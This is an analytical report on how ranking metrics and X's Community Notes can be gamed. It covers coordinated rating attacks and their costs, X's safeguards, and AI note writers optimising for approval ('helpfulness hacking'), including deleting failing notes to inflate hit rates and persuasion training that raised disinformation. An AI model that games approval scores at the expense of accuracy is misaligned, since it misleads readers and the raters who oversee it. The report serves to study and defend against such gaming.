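Polarization and a habit of rating mostly one side's notes made attacks easier. In the worst combination, about 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Even without attackers, the algorithm left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in most conditions. Too few ratings seem to be a large part of the problem, since only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished in a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note.

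The data that Truong and colleagues used to calibrate their simulation included about 1.15 million raters on X, so 20% would be roughly 230,000 accounts, which few groups could organise. Such an attack would also be visible, since the share of the targeted side's notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1% in the simulation.

Blocking a single note takes far fewer people. Laprevotte simulated attacks on real notes from X, trying to promote 10,000 unpublished notes and take down 10,000 published ones. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with a given number of established accounts.

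| Coordinated accounts | Unpublished notes promoted | Published notes taken down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

One account could take down about a quarter of published notes, while even ten accounts could promote less than a fifth of unpublished ones. This is probably mainly because so many published notes only just pass. In Laprevotte's version of the algorithm, the median intercept of notes that X had published was 0.416, barely above the threshold, so one strongly negative rating can be enough to push such a note below it.

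These figures are rough because Laprevotte's version omits several of X's filters and, at X's own settings, passed only about 60% of the notes that X's core algorithm had published. But the difference between promotion and suppression is so large that these omissions probably don't explain all of it.

His rule of publishing by precedent would narrow the difference. If X used it alongside its own rule, one account could take down 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%, but five accounts could promote 17.7% of unpublished notes instead of 4.0%.

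### The safeguards on X

The live system has protections that the simulations mostly leave out. Truong and colleagues included the filter for unreliable raters, while Selvam and colleagues tested only the core formula. Selvam and colleagues list several of the other checks:

- X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. It can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them to see how much it changes.
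- X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that does badly on this measure has to collect more ratings.
- A published note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- If a note attracts many complaints of a particular kind, such as unreliable sources, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

X has also added a check based on ratings from randomly sampled contributors.

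The search for similar accounts is the most direct defense against manufactured agreement. A group that reuses the same accounts on many notes becomes easier to spot each time. Repeated use may also put the accounts among the most active raters, whose ratings X leaves out of the recalculation. Both checks should therefore work better against a long campaign than against a single attack on an important note. The requirement for helpful ratings from both sides adds little, because accounts built to imitate opposing views provide them.

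Once a misleading note appears under a popular post, many more people see and rate it, and their ratings may lead to its removal. The simulations by Selvam and colleagues leave out this effect because they assume that only the attackers add ratings. A false note could still do some damage in the hours before it is removed.

Most of these safeguards are extra conditions for publishing a note, so they do little to help a note that hostile raters have rated down. Discarding the ratings of coordinated accounts can help in both cases. X also gives published notes a small protection against removal by keeping some of them up until their intercept falls below 0.39. That margin would keep up the library note whose score fell to 0.396 after a thirteenth helpful rating, but not a note that received a strongly negative rating from an opponent. A note's status becomes permanent after two weeks, which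 limits the time attackers have, but most readers have already seen the post by then.

Neither Selvam and colleagues nor Truong and colleagues measured how far the full set of safeguards would reduce their success rates. Four of the seven people who wrote *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes. Their assurance that the extra checks help is plausible because they know the system better than outsiders do, but it needs independent testing because they also have an interest in the system's reputation.

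### Agreement compared with wording

Agreement is harder to fake than wording, as advocates of agreement scores argue. One person can make a hostile post more courteous in a minute, without breaking any rule or knowing how the classifier works. Faking agreement takes several accounts with suitable rating histories, and it doesn't work on notes that raters have clearly rejected. The accounts also have to act together, which could expose them.

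No study has directly compared attacks on classifier scores with attacks on agreement-based scores such as those in Community Notes. The 69% success rate against a classifier and the 10.7% rate against Community Notes measure different things, and the attackers had different advantages. The case for agreement-based scores depends more on what each attack requires than on these percentages.

The advantage also applies only when the agreement comes from people. A language model's estimate of what each party would approve of is still a score based on text, so instructions planted in that text might influence it too.

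Agreement scores are much easier to sabotage than civility scores. A civility score depends only on a post's words, so users can't lower it by disliking the post. But when publication requires support from both sides, a few people on either side may be able to block it. A feed that ranked posts by diverse approval would give organised groups a way to push down their opponents' most persuasive posts, which are the most likely to win support from both sides.

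How much manipulation matters depends on what the platform does with the score. If the score decides which correction notes appear, and a false correction would do serious harm, it may be reasonable to accept that some good notes never appear. In a feed, a wrongly demoted post loses readers, and its author may never find out why. A platform could reduce that risk by using agreement only to move posts up, although posts that lost their boost would still fall behind those that kept it.

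## What AI systems do when they are rewarded for the score

A newspaper or political party has to guess what a ranker rewards, but engineers can train an AI system directly on the score, have it draft several versions of a text, and publish only the one most likely to do well. In laboratory studies that measured something besides the score, this kind of training did harm that the score didn't reflect. On X, AI systems now write more than half of the community notes that readers see. They are good at getting the ratings that decide which notes appear, but no published study seems to have systematically checked whether those notes are accurate.

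### Training for low toxicity or high approval

Early evidence comes from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which used toxicity scores to filter a language model's training data and output to stop it from producing abuse. Fairly simple methods lowered the scores a lot, but the treated models became worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in those groups' dialects. After strong treatment, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, so lowering the scores further would have removed a lot of harmless text.

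Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar loss with several detoxification methods. Their models became worse at handling African American English than the English more typical of white Americans. They blame the data used to define toxicity, where harmless posts that use the dialect or mention a minority are too often labeled toxic. A model can therefore lower its toxicity score by avoiding the dialect, which is easier than learning which sentences are insults.

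The score improved partly because these models became less abusive and partly in a way that disadvantaged people whom the classifier misjudged. Both studies used models much weaker than today's, so the size of the loss may be different in current models. The cause could recur with any classifier whose errors fall mainly on one group.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, give a clearer example of gaming. They trained language models to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In the social media task, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. Disinformation rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

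Posts in that experiment only had to please an audience of language models, whereas a community note has to satisfy raters who usually disagree with each other and who can follow its links. That should make falsehood less effective on X, though how much less is an empirical question.

### How AI writers earn their quota

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 through its AI Note Writer API, which lets members of the public run programs that propose notes. People still do all the rating, and AI notes need the same note intercept as human ones. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that AI writers produced 5% to 10% of the notes displayed each day. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported a share of about 18% for early January 2026 and found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May.

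The programme's own staff describe the rules for these writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A new writer must first submit 50 test notes. At least 95% need working links and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion also predicts from the wording whether raters will find each note helpful, and too many low predictions keep the writer out.

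After that, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes

"Helpful" and "not helpful" are the Community Notes algorithm's final verdicts, and "all notes" includes those without a verdict. The main calculation covers 14 days and leaves out notes with no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so it doesn't penalize writers for choosing posts that few people see.

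| Hit rate | Daily quota | Extra notes a day for the next percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 10% | 50 | 30 |
| 15% | 200 | 60 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 0 |

Suppose 200 of a writer's notes count, of which 32 are helpful, 6 are not helpful and 162 have no verdict. Its hit rate is (32 − 6) / 200 = 13%, and its quota is 50 + 3,000 × (0.13 − 0.10) = 140 notes a day. (A separate rule limits the quota to five times the writer's recent daily average, so this writer must have been submitting at least 28 a day.)

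This rule does not apply to people, and most would do badly under it. On notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, human writers average 10.4% helpful and 9.0% not helpful. The difference, a hit rate of 1.4%, would limit an AI writer to the minimum of five notes a day.

A writer can also raise its hit rate without writing better notes. If the writer in the example had noticed early that four of its six unhelpful notes were failing and deleted them, those four would still count in the total but not as failures. The hit rate would be 30 / 200 = 15%, and the quota could rise to 200. This is fairly harmless, because readers would not have seen those notes anyway and deleting them saves raters some work.

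### The Community Writer

The largest AI writer belongs to X. In May, Indicator described the people behind the leading bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six that dominate. Miller and colleagues call X's system the Community Writer and say that it operates through several accounts, under the same quota rules as everyone else's. It works in five steps:

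1. A model predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, and the system skips the least promising ones.
2. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and draft up to three notes apiece, or decline to write one. One version has had extra training on Community Notes data so that it writes what people are likely to find helpful.
3. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each version.
4. Filters reject weak drafts. One predicts whether the note will win helpful status, and another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the sources against any picture or video in the post.
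5. Once a note is up for rating, a further model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This model uses separate counts for raters on the left, in the centre and on the right of the viewpoint scale.

This is much stronger selection than any human writer could manage. Over four weeks in June 2026, the system's widest feed contained 682,889 posts. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 received a helpful note. The two versions of Grok look for evidence and the screenshot filter examines it again, but most of the other selection depends on predicted reactions.

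The approach works as a way of winning ratings. That month, the Community Writer accounted for 41% of all proposed notes, 52% of the notes that X displayed and 55% of the views of displayed notes, but only 22% of the ratings. When someone rated one of its notes, there was a 29% chance that X would eventually display that note, compared with 17% for notes by the best human writers.

All of these results concern ratings, verdicts, speed and views. As evidence of accuracy, Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID vaccines entirely accurate. That study predates the AI writers, so its notes had not gone through any similar selection.

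Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes. The paper interprets this too favourably, as a sign that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because a bot usually writes one first.

### Persuasive but inaccurate notes

X's staff knew about the risk before the first AI writer started. Several of them co-wrote *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), which warned of "helpfulness hacking". An AI system trained to maximize helpfulness ratings might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. The danger would grow as models became better at assembling evidence for almost any claim.

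The most careful comparison with human writers is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI writer used GPT-5-mini and Grok-4-fast, without the special training that X gave one version of Grok, but each note had to pass ClaimOpinion.

X displayed 18.0% of the human writers' notes and 13.1% of the AI writers', but the AI writers were at a disadvantage because they could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first, and human notes collected more ratings (a median of 51 against 22). *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, found the opposite over a similar period, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human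 notes. That comparison included notes on different posts, so the AI writers may have done better partly by choosing easier ones.

Li and Bakker's fairest test used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The recalculated helpfulness scores averaged 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human ones. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining comparisons. The advantage was real but small, and it varied with raters' politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, left-leaning raters showed a similar difference, and right-leaning raters scored AI notes only about 0.01 higher.

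Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings, and these suggest where the advantage came from.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The first row covers ratings of helpful or somewhat helpful, and the others cover not helpful or somewhat helpful. The difference for "incorrect" is not statistically significant. AI notes therefore scored better on tone and sourcing, with no sign that raters thought them more accurate.

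This pattern could come from a writer that had become more persuasive without becoming more truthful, or from an honest writer that was as accurate as the humans but more tactful. The tags do not distinguish these cases, because helpfulness hacking succeeds when raters fail to mark a false note as incorrect.

Source quality is slightly better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the raters. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, sources in the AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in the human notes 3.21. But the database Li and Bakker used covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links. A note can also misrepresent a reliable source.

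The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found numerous inaccurate AI-written Community Notes in 2025, CJR reports. One said that Donald Trump was no longer in office because his presidency had ended in January 2021. Another wrongly claimed that a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the bot that wrote the Boston note was the most prolific contributor at the time and had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks.

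Raters kept all of these notes from public display, but a screenshot of the one about Boston spread anyway, and a senator based a post on it. It is mildly reassuring that raters caught these crude errors, but this is little evidence that they would catch subtle ones from a system that has since had far more practice at satisfying them.

R Street says AI notes have a quality advantage because 88.8% of those that reached a verdict were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. These percentages restate the score, so they can't show whether the score still tracks accuracy. R Street also examined AI notes that raters had rejected and found that they were often accurate but pointless. One correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was a joke. Testing for helpfulness hacking would require examining the notes that raters accepted.

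Helpfulness hacking on X is still a prediction, because the published evidence on the Community Writer covers only approval. *Moloch's Bargain* measured falsehood separately from approval and found that both rose. Measuring falsehood on X would not be especially hard, since fact-checkers could examine random samples of displayed AI and human notes without knowing who wrote them. They would need about 750 notes of each kind to distinguish an error rate of 6% from one of 3%. The Community Writer produced helpful notes on roughly 3,600 posts in June alone.

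### What human feedback corrects

In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. In principle, the suggestions could identify errors that ratings alone would miss.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of collaborative notes. Only 1.8% received helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. This is weak evidence that the collaborative notes were bad, because the median one had five raters, compared with 23 for the median human note, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

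Scores rose as Grok revised the notes. De and colleagues compare the first version with the highest-scoring one, a comparison that would show an improvement even if the revisions were random. They also compare the first version with the last and still find a gain, so some of the improvement is probably real.

It is less clear that the gain came from greater accuracy. De and colleagues looked at 285 revisions in which Grok had adopted a suggestion. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were associated with an increase of 0.085 in the helpfulness score, and suggestions about formatting with an increase of 0.081. Criticism of sources and requests for more context had no statistically significant effect, and whether a suggestion was verifiable did not matter either. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few revisions, but they suggest that raters may reward presentation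 about as much as substance.

That is a reason for caution about De and colleagues' recommendation that X decide which suggestions to adopt partly by how well similar ones have worked before, instead of leaving the decision entirely to a language model. If "worked" means "raised the helpfulness score", the system would learn to favour tidier formatting over better sources.

### A uniform style

Li and colleagues also warned that AI notes would converge on a "bland, 'optimally inoffensive' style" to pass. They thought a system trained only to maximize its predicted score would quickly settle on something safe, so they suggested adding a reward for notes that tried a new style or approach. Miller and colleagues describe no such reward in the Community Writer.

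The AI notes in Li and Bakker's sample were inoffensive, with an average toxicity score of 0.007 compared with 0.020 for human notes, though both scores are very low. They were also longer (36 words against 27), harder to read and more negative in their wording, which doesn't quite fit the idea that AI notes are bland. R Street found that every AI note cited at least one link, while about one in eight human notes cited none.

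These figures are averages, so they don't show how uniform the notes are. Notes can average 36 words because they are all about that long or because half have 20 words and half have 52. A proper test of uniformity would compare the wording of many pairs of notes on similar posts to see whether AI notes resemble each other more than human notes do, and whether the resemblance grows over time. No one seems to have published such a test.

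The systems' design makes convergence likely. The Community Writer uses a single model to choose among its drafts and rejects those that resemble its recent failures. X's checks on collaborative notes reject drafts that are "stylistically unusual". When one system writes half of the displayed notes, its habits become those of the whole programme, even if it varies its wording a little.

Some uniformity may be harmless, because people reading a correction probably care more about whether it is clear and true than whether it is original. But uniformity would matter if some readers found the standard style unconvincing, and the near absence of an AI advantage among right-leaning raters suggests this is possible.

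### Accurate notes that earn nothing

An AI writer can also raise its score by favoring posts on which raters are likely to agree. It can do this without writing any false notes.

X's quota encourages this, because adding accurate notes on a divisive topic can lower it. Suppose the writer with a hit rate of 13% adds 20 accurate notes about an election rumour. The notes get many ratings, but the two sides disagree, so none gets a verdict. The writer's hit rate falls to 26 / 220, or 11.8%, and its quota falls from 140 notes a day to 104.

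The Community Writer's choice of posts has the same bias. Its first model is trained on past posts, each labelled by whether it received a helpful note. A false rumour gets the same label as a post that needs no correction if raters are deadlocked over it, so the model may learn to skip both. In the widest feed, the model discards 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those that later received a helpful note from a human writer.

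Deadlock is a problem on divisive subjects. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta) reports that 60 notes were written on 29 posts that made a false claim about the vote and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, but X displayed none of the 60. People wrote most of the notes and bots wrote 13, so neither had found a wording that both sides would accept.

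R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of AI notes about politics, compared with 5.7% of human ones. This is some evidence that AI writers have not abandoned politics and may do better at it than people. But R Street identified political notes by keyword, so a note correcting the date of a photograph of a politician would count as political. Such a note would be much easier to agree on than one about a claim of electoral fraud.

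Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of helpful notes has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived. But NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). A large rise in the number of helpful notes can therefore leave an important subject mostly uncorrected. This doesn't show that AI writers made coverage worse, since the requirement for agreement limits human notes too.

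Some independent developers have chosen to work on difficult posts. DiResta's bot writes only about American elections, and she still approves each note before it is submitted. She has found that accurate, neutral corrections often fail to persuade the raters. The bot described in Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* covers only American political misinformation, and he expects it to get a low helpfulness rating. A writer with a hit rate of 2% may submit six notes a day, while one that reaches 20% by keeping to subjects people agree on may submit 500.

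## Whether randomness and secrecy make gaming harder

A platform can also discourage gaming by making its rewards harder to predict. It has four main ways to do this:

- *Noise.* The ranker adds a random number to each post's score, so a slightly higher score doesn't reliably move a post up.
- *Random sampling of raters.* The score counts ratings only from people the platform has picked at random, so an organised group can't be sure its votes will matter.
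- *Rotation.* The feed switches between several scores, so a trick that raises one of them works only some of the time.
- *Secrecy.* The platform keeps the formula to itself, so authors have to guess what it rewards.

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that randomness makes a metric harder to game and gaming it, on average, less rewarding. But people may find a partly random metric unfair or confusing and stop trying to do well on it. Random weights also reflect the goal less closely than carefully chosen ones.

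Secrecy works best when people understand the goal without knowing the metric. An author who knows that a feed is meant to favour fair argument can aim for that, while one who doesn't will find the rewards arbitrary. But secrecy becomes less effective as people see who gets rewarded, and staff whose own results depend on the metric may leak it. Manheim therefore thinks a secret metric is most useful if it is used once and then changed, as schools do with exam questions. Even then, people who know the usual kinds of question have an advantage.

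He also considers choosing part of the metric afterwards, for example by discarding any measure that people turn out to have gamed. A feed has to rank posts too soon for this, but a platform could do it when calculating monthly payments to creators.

### Noise in a contest between two authors

Noise can increase gaming. In the model by Milli and colleagues, authors put in more effort when a slightly higher score is more likely to change who ranks first. In the earlier example of two posts about the library closure, the better post led by 1.5 points on average, and each signal had a noise variance of 1. The table shows what happens if the platform adds enough noise to raise that variance to 4 or 16.

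| Noise variance of each signal | Density that sets effort | Effort on civility | Cost to each author | Better post comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.0026 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 0.151 | 0.075 | 0.0035 | 0.773 |
| 16 | 0.093 | 0.046 | 0.0014 | 0.646 |

With a variance of 1, the worse post is usually too far behind for a little extra effort to matter. With a variance of 4, the contest is closer, so both authors game more, and readers see the better post first less often. With a variance of 16, luck affects the order so much that the authors game less, but the better post comes first less than two-thirds of the time.

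Gaming effort peaks when the noise has a variance of 2.25, where the typical size of the noise equals the better post's lead. Effort falls back to its original level only when the variance reaches about 6.8, and by then the better post comes first just 72% of the time. In this example, a platform therefore can't reduce gaming by adding noise without making the ranking much worse.

Noise only harms readers here because both authors are equally good at gaming, so their gaming cancels out and the order is already right without noise. A little noise helps if the worse post's author can game the score with a tenth of the work the other author needs. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 2.25 then raises the better post's chance of coming first from 0.70 to 0.72, because the author who is better at gaming does less of it. The chance falls to 0.69 at a variance of 4 and 0.62 at 16. The gain is small,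 and a platform would need to know a lot about its authors to find the right amount of noise.

### Noise when authors have to clear a bar

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, find larger benefits when people have to meet a fixed standard than when they have to outperform one another. To apply one of their examples to a feed, suppose half the authors write fair posts and half write unfair ones. Promotion is worth 1 to an author, and rewording an unfair post to look fair takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5.

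If the feed promotes every post that looks fair, all the unfair authors reword their posts and get promoted too. The feed then classifies only half of the posts correctly, and no other fixed rule does better. If it instead promotes every post that looks fair and a random half of the rest, rewording raises an unfair post's chance of promotion from 0.5 to 1. That gain doesn't outweigh the effort of rewording, so unfair authors leave their posts unchanged. The feed then classifies all the fair posts and half of the unfair ones correctly, for an accuracy of 0.75. A fixed rule gives the same result if the signal is noisy enough that unfair posts look fair half the time by chance.

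The two models give different results for noise because gaming changes the outcome in only one of them. When equally skilled authors compete, gaming wastes their time but doesn't change their order, so there are no errors for noise to correct. When authors have to meet a threshold, gaming gets unfair posts promoted, and it can be worth accepting some random errors to prevent that.

How much randomness helps also depends on how much effort gaming takes. In the feed example, the best accuracy is 0.5 plus half the effort of rewording, measured as a fraction of what promotion is worth. If that effort is only 0.05, because rewording takes one polite sentence, randomness raises accuracy from 0.5 to just 0.525. If rewording takes more effort than promotion is worth, the platform doesn't need randomness.

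A platform can sometimes raise the cutoff instead. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, people are qualified if their natural score is at least 50 out of 100, and a cutoff of 52 keeps out everyone who isn't. But qualified people with scores of 50 or 51 then have to spend effort to get in. A higher cutoff also doesn't work if unqualified people can reach the highest possible score with little effort, which is a risk with a civility score capped at 1.

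A random rule is also hard to keep. Once authors have stopped rewording, the platform could judge every post correctly by promoting only those that look fair. But authors who expected this would start rewording again. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, whoever runs a random rule that beats every fixed rule will always be tempted to abandon it in this way. A team working to make a ranker more accurate would probably find it hard to leave deliberate errors in place. Braverman and Garg suggest that limiting the information the decision-maker sees may be easier to commit to.

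Noise may also help people who are worse at gaming. Braverman and Garg construct an example with two equally qualified groups, one of which finds gaming harder. With a single cutoff, decisions are less accurate for the smaller group, whether it finds gaming harder or easier. Enough noise makes decisions equally accurate for both groups, and in some cases more accurate overall.

### Switching between scores

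A platform can also publish two classifiers and choose one at random for each decision. Suppose one rewards courteous wording and the other specific questions. Promotion is worth 1 to a poster, fooling either classifier takes effort worth 0.6, and fooling both takes effort worth 1.2.

Suppose promotion is worth 1 to an author, and fooling a classifier takes effort equivalent to 0.6. With a single classifier, the author gains by gaming it. With a random choice between two, fooling one gives only half a chance of promotion, worth 0.5, and fooling both takes 1.2, so the author gives up. But if each classifier takes only 0.4 to fool, the author can fool both for 0.8 and still come out ahead. Randomness also offers no protection if one sentence fools both classifiers, as it might with two of Jigsaw's bridging attributes.

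The platform could deter gaming just as well by requiring posts to pass both classifiers, but it would then reject good posts that fail one, such as a courteous explanation of the budget that asks no questions.

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) tested choosing between classifiers at random. They used data on house prices, credit and card fraud, and simulated people gaming the classifiers. At the level of gaming difficulty where randomising helped most, a random choice between two decision trees was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best single tree. Randomising helped little or not at all when gaming was very easy or very hard. Adding more trees helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy.

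These simulated people had to meet a threshold rather than compete for places, so the results are more relevant to a cut-off, such as the frivolity limit of 0.4 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, than to competition for the top of a feed.

Switching scores on a schedule, such as once a month, gives weaker protection because authors can work out the current score and use it until the next change. It helps only if they learn more slowly than the platform switches. Switching also makes trends hard to follow, because scores from before and after a change aren't comparable.

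### Sampling raters on Community Notes

X uses random sampling to protect Community Notes, where people have usually chosen which notes to rate. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, studied about 184 million ratings from 2021 to 2025 and found that roughly 20% of raters supplied 80% of them. The most active raters were also more polarized and repeatedly rated notes about the same authors. When Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm with different sets of raters, the selection of notes that appeared often depended on a few dozen very active people. Self-selection can therefore distort the results even without an organised attack.

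Selvam and colleagues describe the filter X has introduced. X asks a random sample of contributors to rate a note, but anyone else can rate it too. The system calculates the note's score twice, once from all the ratings and once from only those X asked for. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. For example, a note about the library might score 0.45 overall but only 0.15 in the sample, which would suggest that supporters had sought it out.

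They estimate what this does to the cost of manipulating a single note:

cost = model training + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost per account) + (ratings needed × cost per rating)

Training a model to predict how different sides will rate a note costs almost nothing. An account costs about $3 a month, the price of a cheap phone plan. A rating costs about $0.05, which is ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. If an attacker needs ten ratings and every account's rating counts, the total is

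0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

If only 1% of accounts are in the sample, the attacker needs about 100 accounts for each rating that counts:

0 + (10 × 100 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $3,000.50

The $3,000 figure assumes an illustrative 1% sampling rate, so it is not an estimate of what an attack on X costs today. It buys 1,000 accounts, of which ten are sampled on average, and the attacker has about a 54% chance of getting ten or more into the sample. For a 95% chance, the attacker needs about 1,570 accounts, which cost about $4,700.

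The model leaves out several costs. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 other notes to establish its apparent viewpoint. At $0.05 a rating, this adds $50 for ten accounts, which is more than their phone plans cost, and $5,000 for a thousand. Accounts must also be six months old before they can rate notes, so an attacker who kept paying for ten phone plans during that time would spend $180 instead of $30. The model also omits the possibility that X detects the accounts or that other people rate a bad note down once it appears.

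Other factors left out of the estimate would make attacks cheaper. An attacker who used the same ten accounts on 20 notes in a month without being caught would pay $2 per note. Automation could bring the cost of rating close to zero. Fake accounts may also answer X's requests more reliably than real people. If X asked 1,000 contributors for ratings, ten of them fake, and all the fakes but only 5% of the genuine contributors replied, the fakes would supply about a sixth of the ratings.

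The filter can also make mistakes. It may miss an attack that lifts a note from 0.38 to 0.41, though such a note had nearly passed without the attack. It may also block good notes, because the algorithm keeps scores low when a note has few ratings. By Laprevotte's formula, the library note that everyone found helpful would score 0.61 with 60 ratings but 0.28 with six. X has to allow for this when it decides how large a difference is suspicious.

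The largest omission is that many attackers don't need to buy accounts. The Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review that an account called Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had been rated helpful but lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove the subscribers caused this. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

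Volunteers like these cost nothing, and their rating histories may be genuine. Sampling could reduce their influence, but X's filter only stops notes from being displayed, so it doesn't protect a good note that the volunteers vote down. X could in principle also use the same comparison to keep a note up if the sampled raters still found it helpful.

### Secrecy and openness

Keeping a formula secret can work well for a short time. Geary and Gouk compared their random pair of trees with a single secret tree. At first, the secret tree did as well as the random pair or better. Then the simulated people began to share their results, 5% of which were false. On the card fraud data, they needed only about 100 results to identify the tree and game it, and its accuracy fell below that of the random pair. The random pair kept its advantage even though everyone knew both trees.

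In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) propose partial secrecy, in which a platform publishes a range of possible classifiers and privately chooses one. To be certain of passing, an author would have to satisfy all of them. However, Geary and Gouk found that the advantage of this secrecy also faded once people could tell the possible classifiers apart. When gaming took little effort, people had to probe the classifier deliberately to do so.

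A feed's formula would probably stay secret for longer than 100 posts. The people in the simulation knew which trees were possible and received a clear yes or no. But an author sees only how many people a post reached, which also depends on many other things. However, large publishers have many posts to learn from, and AI systems can test variations quickly. Adding new noise for each viewer wouldn't hide the formula for long, because the noise averages out over thousands of views.

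Random sampling doesn't depend on a lasting secret. X can publish the code for its filter without revealing who will be in the next sample, and an attacker who learns who was in the last one gains little.

X publishes the Community Notes code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings. This helps attackers, who can run the algorithm themselves and train a model to plan their ratings. X's rules forbid using the data for manipulation, but people already breaking the rules are unlikely to follow this one. Selvam and colleagues say X can't make this part of an attack much harder without being less open. Withholding the data might not stop attackers, since anyone who follows politics can guess how the two sides would rate many notes.

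The same openness let researchers find the weaknesses. Selvam and colleagues used the public data to show how a small group could fake agreement, and X introduced the sampling filter before they published. Some of them work for X, so the company might have found this problem without releasing anything. Openness probably mattered more to the work of Truong and colleagues and of Nudo and colleagues, who studied the system from outside and reported problems that X had less reason to publicise.

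Facebook's secrecy about its 2018 ranking weights seems to have hindered critics more than the people gaming the system. Publishers and political parties worked out what the ranking rewarded long before leaked documents let outsiders examine the weights. For a system like Community Notes, the case for openness therefore looks stronger.

The case for disclosure is weaker with a civility classifier. Anyone who can check scores freely can keep rewording an insult until it passes, and the platform can't prevent this by sampling raters at random, because the classifier scores the text without them. A platform could still publish its definition of civility, the classifier's error rates and the weight it gives the score, while limiting how many drafts each person can test.

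## Whether held-back groups and measures can detect gaming

A platform that can't prevent gaming may still be able to detect it if it keeps measuring something the ranker doesn't use. Several groups think this would make prosocial scores safe enough to use. Cunningham and colleagues consider surveys about individual posts and better quality scores the most promising near-term improvements to ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), by a group of researchers, industry staff and policy experts, proposes that platforms always keep some users out of ranking changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent party audit them. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* adds that such checks are useful even without gaming, because metrics also break down when the world changes, as some machine-learning models did during the COVID pandemic.

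Platforms run thousands of experiments a year, but most are too short to reveal gaming. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests before a launch typically last one or two weeks, and comparisons with a held-back group 6 to 12 months.

### What a platform can hold back

In a user holdout, a random group of users keeps the old ranking while everyone else gets the new one. The platform then compares the two groups' behavior and survey answers.

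A held-back measure is a survey question or a set of human labels that the platform uses only to check a score. For a civility score, the question might be "Does this post treat the people it disagrees with fairly?" The platform surveys randomly chosen readers, so an author can't send supporters to answer.

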